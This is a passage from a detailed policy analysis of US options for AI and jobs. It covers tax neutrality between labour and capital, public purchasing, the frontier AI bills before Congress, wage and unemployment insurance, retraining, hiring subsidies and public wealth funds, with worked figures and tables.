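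The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar case against an MIT report on automation and taxes (ITIF 2020). It argued that taxing machinery more heavily would significantly lower wage growth, because investment in machines raises productivity. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, the Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, disputes the idea that self-checkout machines replace cashiers without raising output much. It argues that this idea leaves out the useful work cashiers can do when they are no longer at the till.

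In the model, displaced workers move to other tasks, but the gain is still small if the machine was barely cheaper than the cashier it replaced, and smaller still if she has trouble finding other work. The think tanks have a stronger argument about investment. Congress could narrow the gap by lowering taxes on labour, which would favour the bookkeeper without making software more expensive, but it would need to replace the lost revenue.

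### Research money and government purchasing

Governments could also pay for pro-worker AI directly. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that the US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. They would direct some of it to studying how people and AI can work together well, since some combinations do worse than a person or an AI system alone. That budget is very small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that, by Cochrane's account, companies have put into models and data centres. But it could pay for a lot of research that companies have little reason to do, such as finding out which designs help trainees learn or stop them learning.

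Purchasing would give governments far more influence. American public insurance programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of health care in 2023, 43 per cent of the national total, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. The three economists suggest, for example, that Medicare and Medicaid could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. These nurses could then handle some cases that now go to doctors. State licensing rules often forbid this, so the economists also propose loosening them, which many doctors would oppose.

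They point to a 2009 law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. About 10 per cent of hospitals had such records at first, and nearly all did within a decade. That shows how fast the government can spread a technology, but many American doctors complain that the records have added hours of typing to their week. A programme to buy AI for nurses could create similar burdens unless officials checked how the AI affected their work.

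The three economists would hold prize competitions instead of writing detailed specifications, to avoid choosing one supplier too early. But they doubt that American politicians would tolerate the many publicly funded failures that real competition involves.

### What a guardrail could be

The signatories don't say what the guardrails should prevent, but some could apply to how employers use AI. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, has used AI to analyse video from the homes of workers in Colombia and send managers screenshots when someone eats at a desk or looks at a phone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest updating health and safety rules to limit such monitoring and the use of untested AI that could put workers at risk. These rules would protect people who have jobs, but they could also make employing people more expensive, which would give some firms another reason to automate.

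The three economists also want the law to give workers more control over their expertise. A firm can record how its best bookkeeper handles difficult accounts, train software on the recordings and then dismiss her. Few people would agree to train their own replacement, and a legal right to refuse or to be paid would let her bargain over the use of her expertise.

Advance notice of layoffs is another possible guardrail. A 1988 federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to warn them 60 days before a mass layoff. Extending the notice period would give workers more time, and requiring employers to say whether AI was a reason would give researchers some information. Neither change would affect the kinds of AI that companies build.

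Competition rules might help steer AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that start-ups design products to suit the few dominant AI companies, which are their potential customers or acquirers. Stricter merger review could leave room for companies with other ideas, but it could also produce more companies selling automation, if that is what employers want to buy. Still, it would counter the problem Cochrane warns about, in which established companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors.

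The most far-reaching version would require developers to get approval before releasing a powerful model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was not on the letter's original list of signatories, proposed something like this in July. According to Guggenheim, Hassabis suggested that testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs the equivalent of a licensing system, without authority from Congress and mostly in secret.

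Cochrane's objection to approval is about censorship, not jobs. He said on the Cato Institute podcast that chatbots are a means of communication, and that governments which regulate communication in advance end up censoring it. He predicted that a regulator would first test a model by asking it who won the 2020 election.

### The bills in Congress

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three serious bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress or in draft as of 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe no provisions on jobs in any of them.

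The SAFE AI Act comes closest to affecting employment. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's AI gains capabilities, which might give workers more time to adjust. But the limit would control the pace of AI development rather than its direction, so AI could still replace the same workers eventually. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

The limits of these bills are clearest in how they define harm. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident, so the loss of a million bookkeeping jobs to an AI model would not qualify.

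Other proposals do deal with jobs, but mostly by collecting information. The worker-protection part of the U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), includes disclosures under the layoff-notice law, employment forecasts for occupations that AI could affect, and a study of rapid assistance for workers who have to adjust. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) called understanding AI's effect on the workforce a central part of the draft. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

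Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, has a separate bill on jobs. It would require a detailed study of AI's effects on the economy and of the skills workers will need, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff, Blunt Rochester, & Hirono Introduce Bill*.

| Proposal | Form | Main measures | What it does about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities | No known provision |
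| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before release of advanced models | No known provision |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | No known provision |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | National AI framework that would override state laws for three years | Layoff disclosures, forecasts and studies |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Senate bill | A study of AI and the workforce | The study |
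| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senate bill | Quarterly reports on AI's effects on jobs | Employers and agencies report layoffs, hiring and unfilled vacancies |

The chances of any bill passing before this Congress ends in early January look poor. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A senior Democratic aide told Guggenheim in July that Democrats saw little point in negotiating a text before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House.

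None of these proposals would even up taxes, buy AI that helps nurses or change what developers want to build. So far, members of Congress have responded to the danger of AI killing people and to the lack of data about jobs, but have barely taken up the letter's request to steer AI towards complementing workers.

### Whether anyone can choose the right AI

Noah Smith thinks nobody could carry out that request. In Noahpinion, he argues that inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions, and that they know least about the most general ones. In 1765, James Watt could not have foreseen most of what steam power would do, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith writes that a panel of AI experts would do no better and would hand out rewards and punishments "essentially at random".

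His radiologist example shows how this could go wrong. An agency that took Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 would have classed the software as a substitute for workers and taxed it, holding back a tool that turned out to help radiologists.

One occupation isn't enough to show that prediction always fails, and Smith chose a case in which a well-known expert was wrong. But Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give more evidence for his side. They describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and compare it with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, though the assistant is meant to support workers' independence and the app to control them. They can't say which use employers will settle on. If an inventor's product can become either tool, a rule about what the inventor may build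 won't determine how employers use it.

Smith goes further and suggests that today's AI may already complement workers, in which case any large intervention could make them worse off. The employment figures he relies on cover the whole country or broad age groups, so they could miss the weaker employment among young people in office jobs exposed to AI. His argument about foresight is stronger because it doesn't depend on the current figures.

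In the post that Axios quoted, Acemoglu replies that the industry already has a direction, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. If he is right, leaving companies alone means accepting the direction they have chosen, which is also a bet on the future. But his reply doesn't explain how officials would recognise a better direction.

Henderson objects that "steer" sounds like government control. Cochrane asks who would decide what "benefits society", people spending their own money or officials whom some political movement would soon capture. He pointed out on the podcast that taxi firms wanted protection from Uber, and that Uber drivers may now want it from Waymo's driverless cars. Politicians who promised AI that complements workers would hear first from workers with good lobbyists.

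That is a serious risk, but the US government already steers AI. It taxes people more heavily than software, pays for nearly half of health care and decides which AI research to fund. These decisions will influence the technology whether or not officials think about workers when they make them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say they don't want the government to dictate precisely how anyone uses AI.

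Some signatories ask for even less. Tom Cunningham asked for research, and an executive could follow Mordecai Kurz's principle of augmenting workers without waiting for a law. Someone who takes "steer" in Kurz's sense can sign the letter without endorsing much new state power, though Kurz also wants the government to pursue the principle.

### Measures that need no forecast

Smith's objection is strongest against attempts to choose between inventions, and it weakens as people start to use the inventions. Watt could not have predicted the power loom, but by 1820 its effect on handloom weavers was plain to see. A policy can avoid the objection if it depends on what officials can observe rather than what they predict.

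Evening up the tax rates on labour and capital does this best. Officials don't have to know whether the bookkeeper's software will replace her, because the firm decides, at prices that no longer favour one choice. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the tax study, Acemoglu said that the beauty of the approach was "leaving automation decisions in the private sector". It would hardly count as steering in the sense that worries Henderson, and critics of the letter who dislike government favours could support it. Higher taxes on equipment might still reduce investment too much, and the county evidence suggests caution.

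The special tax on automation does much worse, because officials would have to decide which tasks machines should do and which people should do, and keep revising the list as AI improved. It is unclear how they would classify software that does three of a job's ten tasks and helps a worker with the other seven.

Limits on surveillance are workable because an inspector can see a camera in a worker's home. Notice of layoffs is workable too, but neither measure would do much to change what AI companies develop. Looser licensing would let nurses and junior staff try new tools without anyone first deciding which tools are best.

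Grants and purchasing require some guesswork, but officials can test their guesses. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a tool that converts between text and speech so that couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. Researchers compared reviews from before and after the change and found that these couriers had caught up with their colleagues and then overtaken them. A public hospital could similarly test a diagnostic tool in a few wards and measure its effects on nurses' work, pay and hiring as well as on patients. If the results were bad, the hospital could stop buying the tool, having spent only the price of a trial.

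Approval before release is the least suitable way to protect jobs. A regulator can test whether a model helps a user make a biological weapon, because the model already has that ability before release. But its effect on employment depends on what millions of firms do afterwards. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a regulator would have had to guess its effect on every occupation in the country. Even with four years of payroll records, its effect on junior office workers is still unsettled.

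## Worker support and safety nets

The July letter does not specifically ask for wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits, retraining, hiring incentives or help with moving. In his column on the letter, Casey Newton of Platformer suggested ideas from two researchers. Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution until June 2026, had proposed wage insurance and incentives for employers to hire younger workers. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards had called for an overhaul of unemployment insurance and for paying people to move after losing a job. Newton doesn't say whether either signed the letter.

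Gina Raimondo, who signed the letter, was already raising money for worker support. Boak (2026) reported in June, in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, had founded RAISE US, a nonprofit with more than $500 million for education and training. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. At a hypothetical $10,000 per course, $500 million would train 50,000 people, which is enough to find out what works but far too few for a safety net.

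### Kinder, Edwards and the Brookings framework

In *The messy middle*, Kinder expects a period, possibly lasting decades, in which most jobs survive but AI takes over many of the best-paid ones done at a computer. She compares it with the loss of about 8 million American manufacturing jobs over three decades. The economy added more than five times as many jobs elsewhere, but the towns that lost their factories suffered badly. She wants help to go only to people who lose their jobs, because a universal cheque big enough to replace a software engineer's salary would also let hospital cleaners and police officers stop working.

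Edwards is less worried. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she says the vast majority of people who lose their jobs to AI will find others, and calls the idea of a permanently idle class "borderline absurd". But she thinks the United States needs a better safety net anyway, and asks what a government would do differently if 7.5 million people lost their jobs instead of 7 million.

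Edwards's view implies that a displaced bookkeeper needs money, and perhaps advice and a course, until she finds her next job, but on Kinder's view she may not find a comparable one. In *It's Time to Build the Breakwater*, Kinder (2026) wrote in December that policymakers had so far mostly tried to count job losses, support people who lose their jobs and train them for something new. She supports all three, but says none of them answers a nurse practitioner in Buffalo who asked whether her son's job in corporate sales would still exist. Kinder therefore also wants to slow displacement itself, and wants the government to create good jobs for white-collar workers if such jobs become scarce. She hasn't settled what those jobs would pay or who would run them.

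Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published two weeks before the letter, sorts the available measures into four types:

- **Brakes** slow the replacement of people without discouraging the use of AI. An example is a law that requires a human to make certain decisions.
- **Steers** influence what employers and workers choose. Governments could buy AI that supports staff, or encourage young people to go into nursing and the building trades.
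- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work. They include unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work itself, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of some of the wealth AI creates.

Under this scheme, the letter's closing sentence asks for steers and perhaps, since it mentions guardrails, for brakes. The scheme is useful because proposals about AI and jobs often address different problems. A tax on automation is meant to prevent job losses, while wage insurance helps people who have already lost their jobs. But Brookings recommends using all four types, so its framework is little help to a legislature that can afford only one.

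### Wage insurance

The United States has already tried wage insurance. Congress added it in 2002 to Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and let the whole programme lapse in July 2022. To qualify under the last version, a worker had to be at least 50 and take a new job paying no more than $50,000 a year. The government then paid half the difference between the worker's old and new wages for up to two years, up to $10,000 in total.

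For example, a 55-year-old who moved from a $48,000 factory job to a $36,000 warehouse job would receive half the $12,000 annual gap, or $500 a month. She would reach the $10,000 limit after 20 months. Over two years, she would lose $24,000 in wages and get back about 42 per cent of it.

The rule would have done much less for the people Kinder has in mind. In *The messy middle* she describes an official at the US foreign aid agency, nearly 50, who earned about $200,000 until the government dismantled the agency. The official's best prospect was a teaching job paying about $80,000. She also met a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties who had earned about $200,000 and was making $30,000 to $40,000 as an Uber driver. AI didn't cause either job loss, but Kinder thinks many office workers could soon be in the same position.

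| Worker | Old pay | New pay | Total payment under the old rule | Share of two years' lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker, 55 (invented) | $48,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | 42% |
| Aid official, nearly 50 | $200,000 | $80,000 | Nothing | 0% |
| Engineer, early sixties | $200,000 | About $35,000 | $10,000, if driving for Uber counted as a job | 3% |

The official would have been too young to qualify, and her new salary would have been too high. The engineer would have reached the limit in under seven weeks. Congress could raise both limits, but half of the drop in the official's salary is $60,000 a year. She would then receive $140,000 for the same work her colleagues do for $80,000, and their taxes would help pay for it.

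There is good evidence that wage insurance helped the workers it was meant for. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for claiming, because their prospects were otherwise much the same. They found that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two years, and total earnings over four years by roughly $18,000.

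The employment effect amounts to 8 to 18 extra weeks of work over two years. The government therefore paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more in tax, and Hyman and his colleagues concluded that the programme paid for itself. But Kinder points out that far too few workers received it.

Anthropic calls evidence from Canada and Germany "less encouraging". In the Canadian trial, researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 per cent of their lost pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within about six months. The offer was more generous than the American one, but it raised the share who found such a job in time by only about 4 percentage points. The random selection gives the Canadian study the stronger design. The American workers were older and had lost their jobs to trade, so wage insurance may do more for people who would otherwise hold out for a job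 at their old pay.

Neither study shows what would happen if a whole occupation shrank. Suppose 100 displaced bookkeepers apply for 60 jobs as receptionists, and half of the bookkeepers have wage insurance. Those with insurance will accept lower pay, so they may get most of the jobs. A researcher would then find that wage insurance works very well, even though there would still be only 60 jobs. In a small programme this hardly matters, because most of the competition comes from people outside it. In a large one, the insured bookkeepers would mostly take jobs from other unemployed people, and could also push down receptionists' wages.

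### Unemployment insurance

American states pay unemployment insurance to employees who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The benefits typically replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a maximum that varies a lot between states, and last 26 weeks in most of them. California's maximum was $450 a week in 2025, which is 12 per cent of the engineer's old salary, and his benefits ran out after six months.

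Edwards told Platformer that unemployment insurance was designed for manufacturing workers of the 1920s. It leaves out the self-employed and most people who quit. Employers' taxes go up when their former workers claim benefits, so they have a reason to dispute the claims. Even people who qualify don't always get paid. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 were not rising along with unemployment.

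Edwards would replace the system with three benefits. The first would be generous but short, and almost anyone out of work could walk into an office and get it. People still looking for work when it ended would apply for a second, longer benefit that came with counselling and job market information. The third would help people who still couldn't find work to move, start a small business, or train for an occupation with a serious shortage, such as nursing or teaching.

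Edwards doesn't give amounts, durations or a cost for any of her proposed changes. One of them could also backfire. Employers pay a higher tax if they lay off more people, and Edwards wants to end this because it gives them so much power over unemployment claims. But the higher tax also makes layoffs slightly more expensive, including layoffs due to AI. Congress could keep the higher tax and take away employers' power to dispute claims.

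*The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) calculates that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks after the 2008 financial crisis raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 of a percentage point. The usual objection to longer benefits is that people stop looking for work. A state's benefits lasted longer if its unemployment rate was high, but the first estimates of that rate were often wrong, so some states got extra weeks by mistake. The paper finds that these states did hardly any worse than others.

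After a recession, though, most of the old jobs come back. If AI permanently reduces demand for bookkeepers, longer benefits would give them more time to search, but they would need to find a different kind of job. A trigger based on national unemployment could miss them altogether. If 750,000 bookkeepers lost their jobs and kept looking for work, the American unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Under Anthropic's plan, help for hard-hit industries, which could include extended income support and subsidised retraining, would start only when national unemployment reached about 10 per cent. Kinder expects job losses to be concentrated in a few occupations, and those workers could wait years for a recession to push unemployment that high.

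Unemployment insurance also does nothing for people who never got a job, such as the young people missing from AI-exposed occupations in the ADP records, and wage insurance can't help them because they have no former wage to insure. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to new entrants who have documented a job search, but again only if unemployment reached about 10 per cent.

### Retraining

Politicians in both American parties like retraining, but it has a poor record. Brookings quotes the phrase "train and pray", which former labor secretary Tom Perez helped popularize.

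Trade Adjustment Assistance was the largest test of such support for displaced workers. A worker qualified if her firm had lost business to imports or moved production abroad. The government paid for her training and could support her income for up to 130 weeks, including any weeks on ordinary unemployment benefits. But Fortune (2026) reports that some workers' benefits ended before their courses did, and that many never received support because of bureaucracy or a lack of funds. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) also found that the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, it served five million workers in 60 years, which is about 83,000 a year.

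The two best-known evaluations of the programme disagree. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Labor Department compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group.

Benjamin Hyman, one of the economists who later studied wage insurance, found a much better result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Before workers could join the programme, an official had to investigate whether they had lost their jobs because of trade, and some officials approved far more applications than others. Groups of workers were assigned to officials almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose officials were lenient or strict. Those who got in gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about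 $50,000 more in total.

Hyman's study is more convincing. People with poor prospects are more likely to sign up for years of retraining, and Mathematica could match participants only on what its records showed. Four years is also a short time to judge a course that can take two. But Hyman found that the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years, so even in the better study, the new skills didn't keep their value.

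Training for particular industries has done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that trained low-wage workers for jobs local employers wanted to fill, in fields such as health care and information technology. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent, mainly because people moved into better-paid industries and occupations. Anthropic wants grants for programmes like these.

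The programmes accepted only applicants who passed a screening, which probably improved their results. They also took low earners and moved them into better-paid jobs. An accountant earning $90,000 would gain nothing from a course that leads to a $45,000 job in computer support, unless she had already lost her job and had no hope of finding another at similar pay.

The bigger problem is which jobs to retrain people for. Kinder compares retraining office workers to musical chairs, because AI may reduce demand for accountants, analysts and paralegals at the same time. If many of them tried to become plumbers, as people often suggest, she says they would either wait years for training places or push down plumbers' pay, which is good partly because there are few plumbers. She admits that office workers might retrain more easily than factory workers did, since they already have degrees and AI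 could shorten the courses.

Retraining could speed up automation. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire* describes research by Emadi, who argues that when many workers leave an occupation to retrain, the remaining workers become scarcer and more expensive, so employers automate their jobs sooner. This happens only if the displaced workers all need the same training, the technology is nearly cheap enough to adopt, and too few people still do the work by hand. The last condition is unlikely to be met soon in large occupations such as bookkeeping, so the risk is mostly to small, specialised ones.

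### Incentives to hire young people

Professional firms have usually trained juniors by giving them routine work. In *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, Kinder (2026) argues that this way of training won't last if AI does that work. In a residency, new doctors learn by treating patients under supervision, and in the United States public money covers part of hospitals' training costs.

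AI can raise the net cost of training a junior worker. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and she does $50,000 worth of document review, so training her costs the firm $10,000 a year. If AI can do the same review for $5,000, her work is worth only $5,000 and training her costs $55,000. The firm may still need experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire them from a rival that paid for their training. No firm will train new lawyers if they all rely on rivals to do it.

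Unlike many proposals for AI and jobs, a subsidy for trainees would correct a market failure that most economists recognise. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Kinder proposes to pay for it with a "workforce reinvestment fund". Industries that cut jobs for young people would have to pay into it, and firms would get their money back only if they offered white-collar apprenticeships. Firms that trained people would then no longer be at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't.

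Kinder says that polling by David Autor, who signed the letter, found the idea very popular, and that Mallory McMorrow included it in her 2026 Senate campaign in Michigan. But Kinder hasn't said how much firms would pay, how long an apprenticeship would last or what fall in hiring would count as a cut. Edwards, speaking about AI companies rather than Kinder's fund, said that if a government makes a company pay in a targeted way, "they'll get out of it". Employers could rename existing junior jobs as apprenticeships, or move the work to a contractor in another industry.

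A plain hiring subsidy has a different weakness, because it also pays for hires that firms would have made anyway. If a payment of $10,000 per trainee persuades a firm to hire 12 trainees instead of 10, the government spends $120,000 to create two jobs. The government could pay only for hires above last year's number, but then a firm that had kept its trainees would get less than one that had recently fired them.

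Anthropic has proposed tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, which would help existing workers. It acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as a similar credit did during the pandemic.

Hiring incentives work best if AI takes over routine tasks but firms still need senior people. If demand for senior lawyers also falls, for example, the government will have paid firms to train people for jobs that don't exist. Nobody knows yet which will happen, which is a reason to start with apprenticeships that teach skills other employers can use.

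### Help with moving

Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered relocation aid. A worker with no suitable job nearby and an offer elsewhere could get 90 per cent of her moving costs plus a lump sum of up to $1,250. Fortune reports that displaced workers rarely moved to where the jobs were, and that many instead took worse-paid service jobs or stopped working.

Understandably, a small grant persuaded few people to move. A homeowner who leaves a declining town sells her house for less than one costs in a growing city, and her husband may have to give up his job. But Hyman found that workers in the most disrupted regions were more likely to move to better labour markets if they got into the programme, so the full package of support may have helped where the moving grant alone did not.

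Edwards's proposed long-term benefit would include money for moving, but she hasn't said how much. Relocation helps most when a type of job is scarce in one place and plentiful in another. A steelworker whose mill had closed could move to a town where a mill was still hiring. But software can replace bookkeepers in Ohio and Texas in the same month, so a bookkeeper who moved would probably still need a new occupation. Moving would be more useful if AI hurts some cities much more than others, as the claims from around San Francisco might suggest.

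### From imports to AI

Most of the American evidence on displaced workers comes from people who lost jobs to trade, and The Century Foundation proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to people who lose theirs to technology. The program's training, income support, wage insurance and moving aid cover nearly everything Kinder and Edwards suggest for people who have lost a job.

But OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now* explains that to qualify for the programme, workers had to show that something such as rising imports or work moving abroad had affected their jobs. An investigator can check import figures and see that a factory has closed, but would find it much harder to tell whether AI had caused a layoff, since even the company's managers may not know. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors encountered the same problem when discussing an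 "AI Adjustment Insurance" based on the trade programme. If benefits depended on AI being the cause, workers would also have a reason to press their employer to blame it.

Edwards avoids the problem by ignoring why a worker lost their job. She says a government should respond to "the person, not the former employer". Her approach costs more because it also helps people whose layoffs have nothing to do with AI, but nobody has to wait for an investigation.

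The age of the affected workers is another difference. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators. When telephone companies automated the switchboards, women who were already operators suffered, but younger women went into other occupations and did no worse than earlier generations. Wage insurance for older workers suits that pattern, but in the payroll data on AI, young workers are falling behind. They may find it harder to switch occupations if AI takes over junior work in several professions at once.

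The trade studies are still useful despite these differences. People over 50 will probably still respond to wage insurance, because their reasons for refusing a worse-paid job don't depend on why they lost their last one. The earnings gains from retraining are much less likely to recur, because they occurred when the economy was creating plenty of other jobs.

### What legislatures have done

According to Brookings, state legislatures had passed several laws on AI and work by the end of June 2026, most of which restrict the use of AI. In 2025, Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Some of these laws are mainly meant to protect patients and consumers, and none of the laws Brookings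 describes gives money to workers who have lost their jobs.

New Jersey lawmakers had proposed bills to create a right to retraining, and New York lawmakers had proposed bills to tax companies that replace workers or deny those companies subsidies. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, set up a commission of business and labour leaders and policy experts to recommend ways to protect workers' economic security.

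Congress has done less. In April, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter to Congress praising existing bills on workers' civil rights, surveillance at work and labour-market data. None of those bills would support people after a layoff. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, wants federal protections that states could add to but not weaken. A federal bill on the right to retraining, which dates from before the pandemic, was not advancing in June. Third Way, a centrist think tank, has called for better unemployment insurance and federal wage insurance in a memo reported by The Hill. Congress does not appear to have passed either, or revived Trade Adjustment Assistance, by early December 2026.

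### Five questions for wage insurance

Of all these proposals, wage insurance is the closest to something a committee could vote on, mainly because Congress could copy a law it once had. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter as a company, has a version that covers most of the five questions: who acts, how, when, who pays and by what date.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the federal government would make temporary, capped payments to displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. The payments would start when a worker takes the new job, whether or not national unemployment has risen. Anthropic cites American evidence that savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue could cover the cost. Anthropic in effect wants the measure now, but gives no date.

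It also leaves out the share of lost pay, the cap, the age limit and whether a worker must show that she lost her job because of AI. The old trade rule could supply the first three. If two million people received an average of $5,000 a year (both figures are guesses), the programme would cost $10 billion a year before any savings. Congress would then have to decide whether to keep the $50,000 limit on the new salary, which holds down the cost, or raise it to cover the office workers Kinder worries about.

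## New institutions and how to pay for them

Ajay Agrawal called for people to "re-architect our political and economic systems" in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release. This is the largest demand from any organiser, but he doesn't name a system to replace or an institution to build. Gita Gopinath, a signatory and former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, discussed "innovative policies with global reach" in *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (2023), a phrase that leaves open who would make and enforce them.

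Other people have proposed more specific options, including a government unit that tracks AI's economic effects, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, investment accounts for individuals, a basic income, and a scheme for sharing gains between countries. The tracking unit would cost little. All the others need company shares or a lot of tax revenue, and AI may shrink the tax base most governments rely on.

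### A unit to track AI's effects

The tracking unit in Anthropic's framework would be a small office like the Council of Economic Advisers, which Congress created in 1946 to help manage the return to a peacetime economy. AI companies would have to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers, and the office could combine those reports with official statistics. Its staff would flag when a response was needed, track AI in each sector of the economy, and stress-test public institutions. For example, they might check whether Ohio could pay unemployment benefits on time if claims tripled in three months.

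A president could ignore such an office or put pressure on it. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. A White House adviser who announced that AI was destroying jobs might be dismissed too. Congress could instead put the office on its own staff, like the Congressional Budget Office, whose director a president can't dismiss. Independence would be especially important if the office's warnings automatically triggered payments, since billions of dollars would then depend on its judgement.

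### A public wealth fund

A public or sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns on its citizens' behalf. More than 60 countries have one, according to The Fulcrum. Norway built the largest, worth $2.1 trillion, from its oil revenue, and the fund now brings the government more money than oil profits do. Alaska also invests part of its oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend.

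OpenAI's 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed an American fund in April 2026. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" by making long-term investments in AI companies and in firms that use AI. It could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to start the fund. Gardels quotes the passage on the fund at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

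Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested two ways to do it. Gardels cites Altman's earlier proposal for a yearly tax on companies above a certain size, equal to 2.5 per cent of their market value and payable in shares. In the summer of 2026 Altman reportedly proposed that each leading American AI developer contribute 5 per cent of its equity, with Alaska's fund as the model (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*). If the 5 per cent is a single payment, the earlier plan would eventually give the public far more, passing 5 per cent of a company in the third year and reaching half after about 27 years.

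A fund has to be very large to pay each person much. A $1 trillion fund could probably pay out 4 per cent of its value, or $40 billion, each year without shrinking. The United States has about 270 million adults, so each would get about $150 a year.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout at 4% | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| $42.6 billion (5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation) | $1.7 billion | $6 |
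| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $150 |
| $2.1 trillion (as large as Norway's) | $84 billion | $310 |
| $7 trillion (Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate for his bill) | $280 billion | $1,040 |
| $81 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 |

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of $81 trillion. AI companies would have to be worth $20 trillion in total for 5 per cent stakes in them to supply even $1 trillion. A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give each adult enough to buy one sandwich a year. Trump, however, told reporters in June that public stakes in AI companies "would make 'em rich", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported.

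Getting money out of the shares is another difficulty. A government makes money from shares by collecting dividends or by selling the shares at a profit (Fortune, 2026). Young, fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, so a fund that owned nothing but AI start-ups would have to sell some of its shares every year to pay people.

There is still a good argument for holding AI shares. If AI replaces many workers and AI companies earn huge profits, the fund will be worth most when people most need the money. The fund will lose value if AI disappoints, but people will then keep their jobs. This protection could fail if competition pushes AI prices so low that AI companies earn little while their customers still lay off workers. OpenAI's broader range of investments would guard against that.

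A government that bought or accepted AI shares now would also be getting them near the top of a boom. In August, the Congressional Research Service warned in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that American share prices were historically high. It noted that canals, railways and internet companies had all attracted too much investment before prices fell.

### Sanders's bill and Trump's stakes

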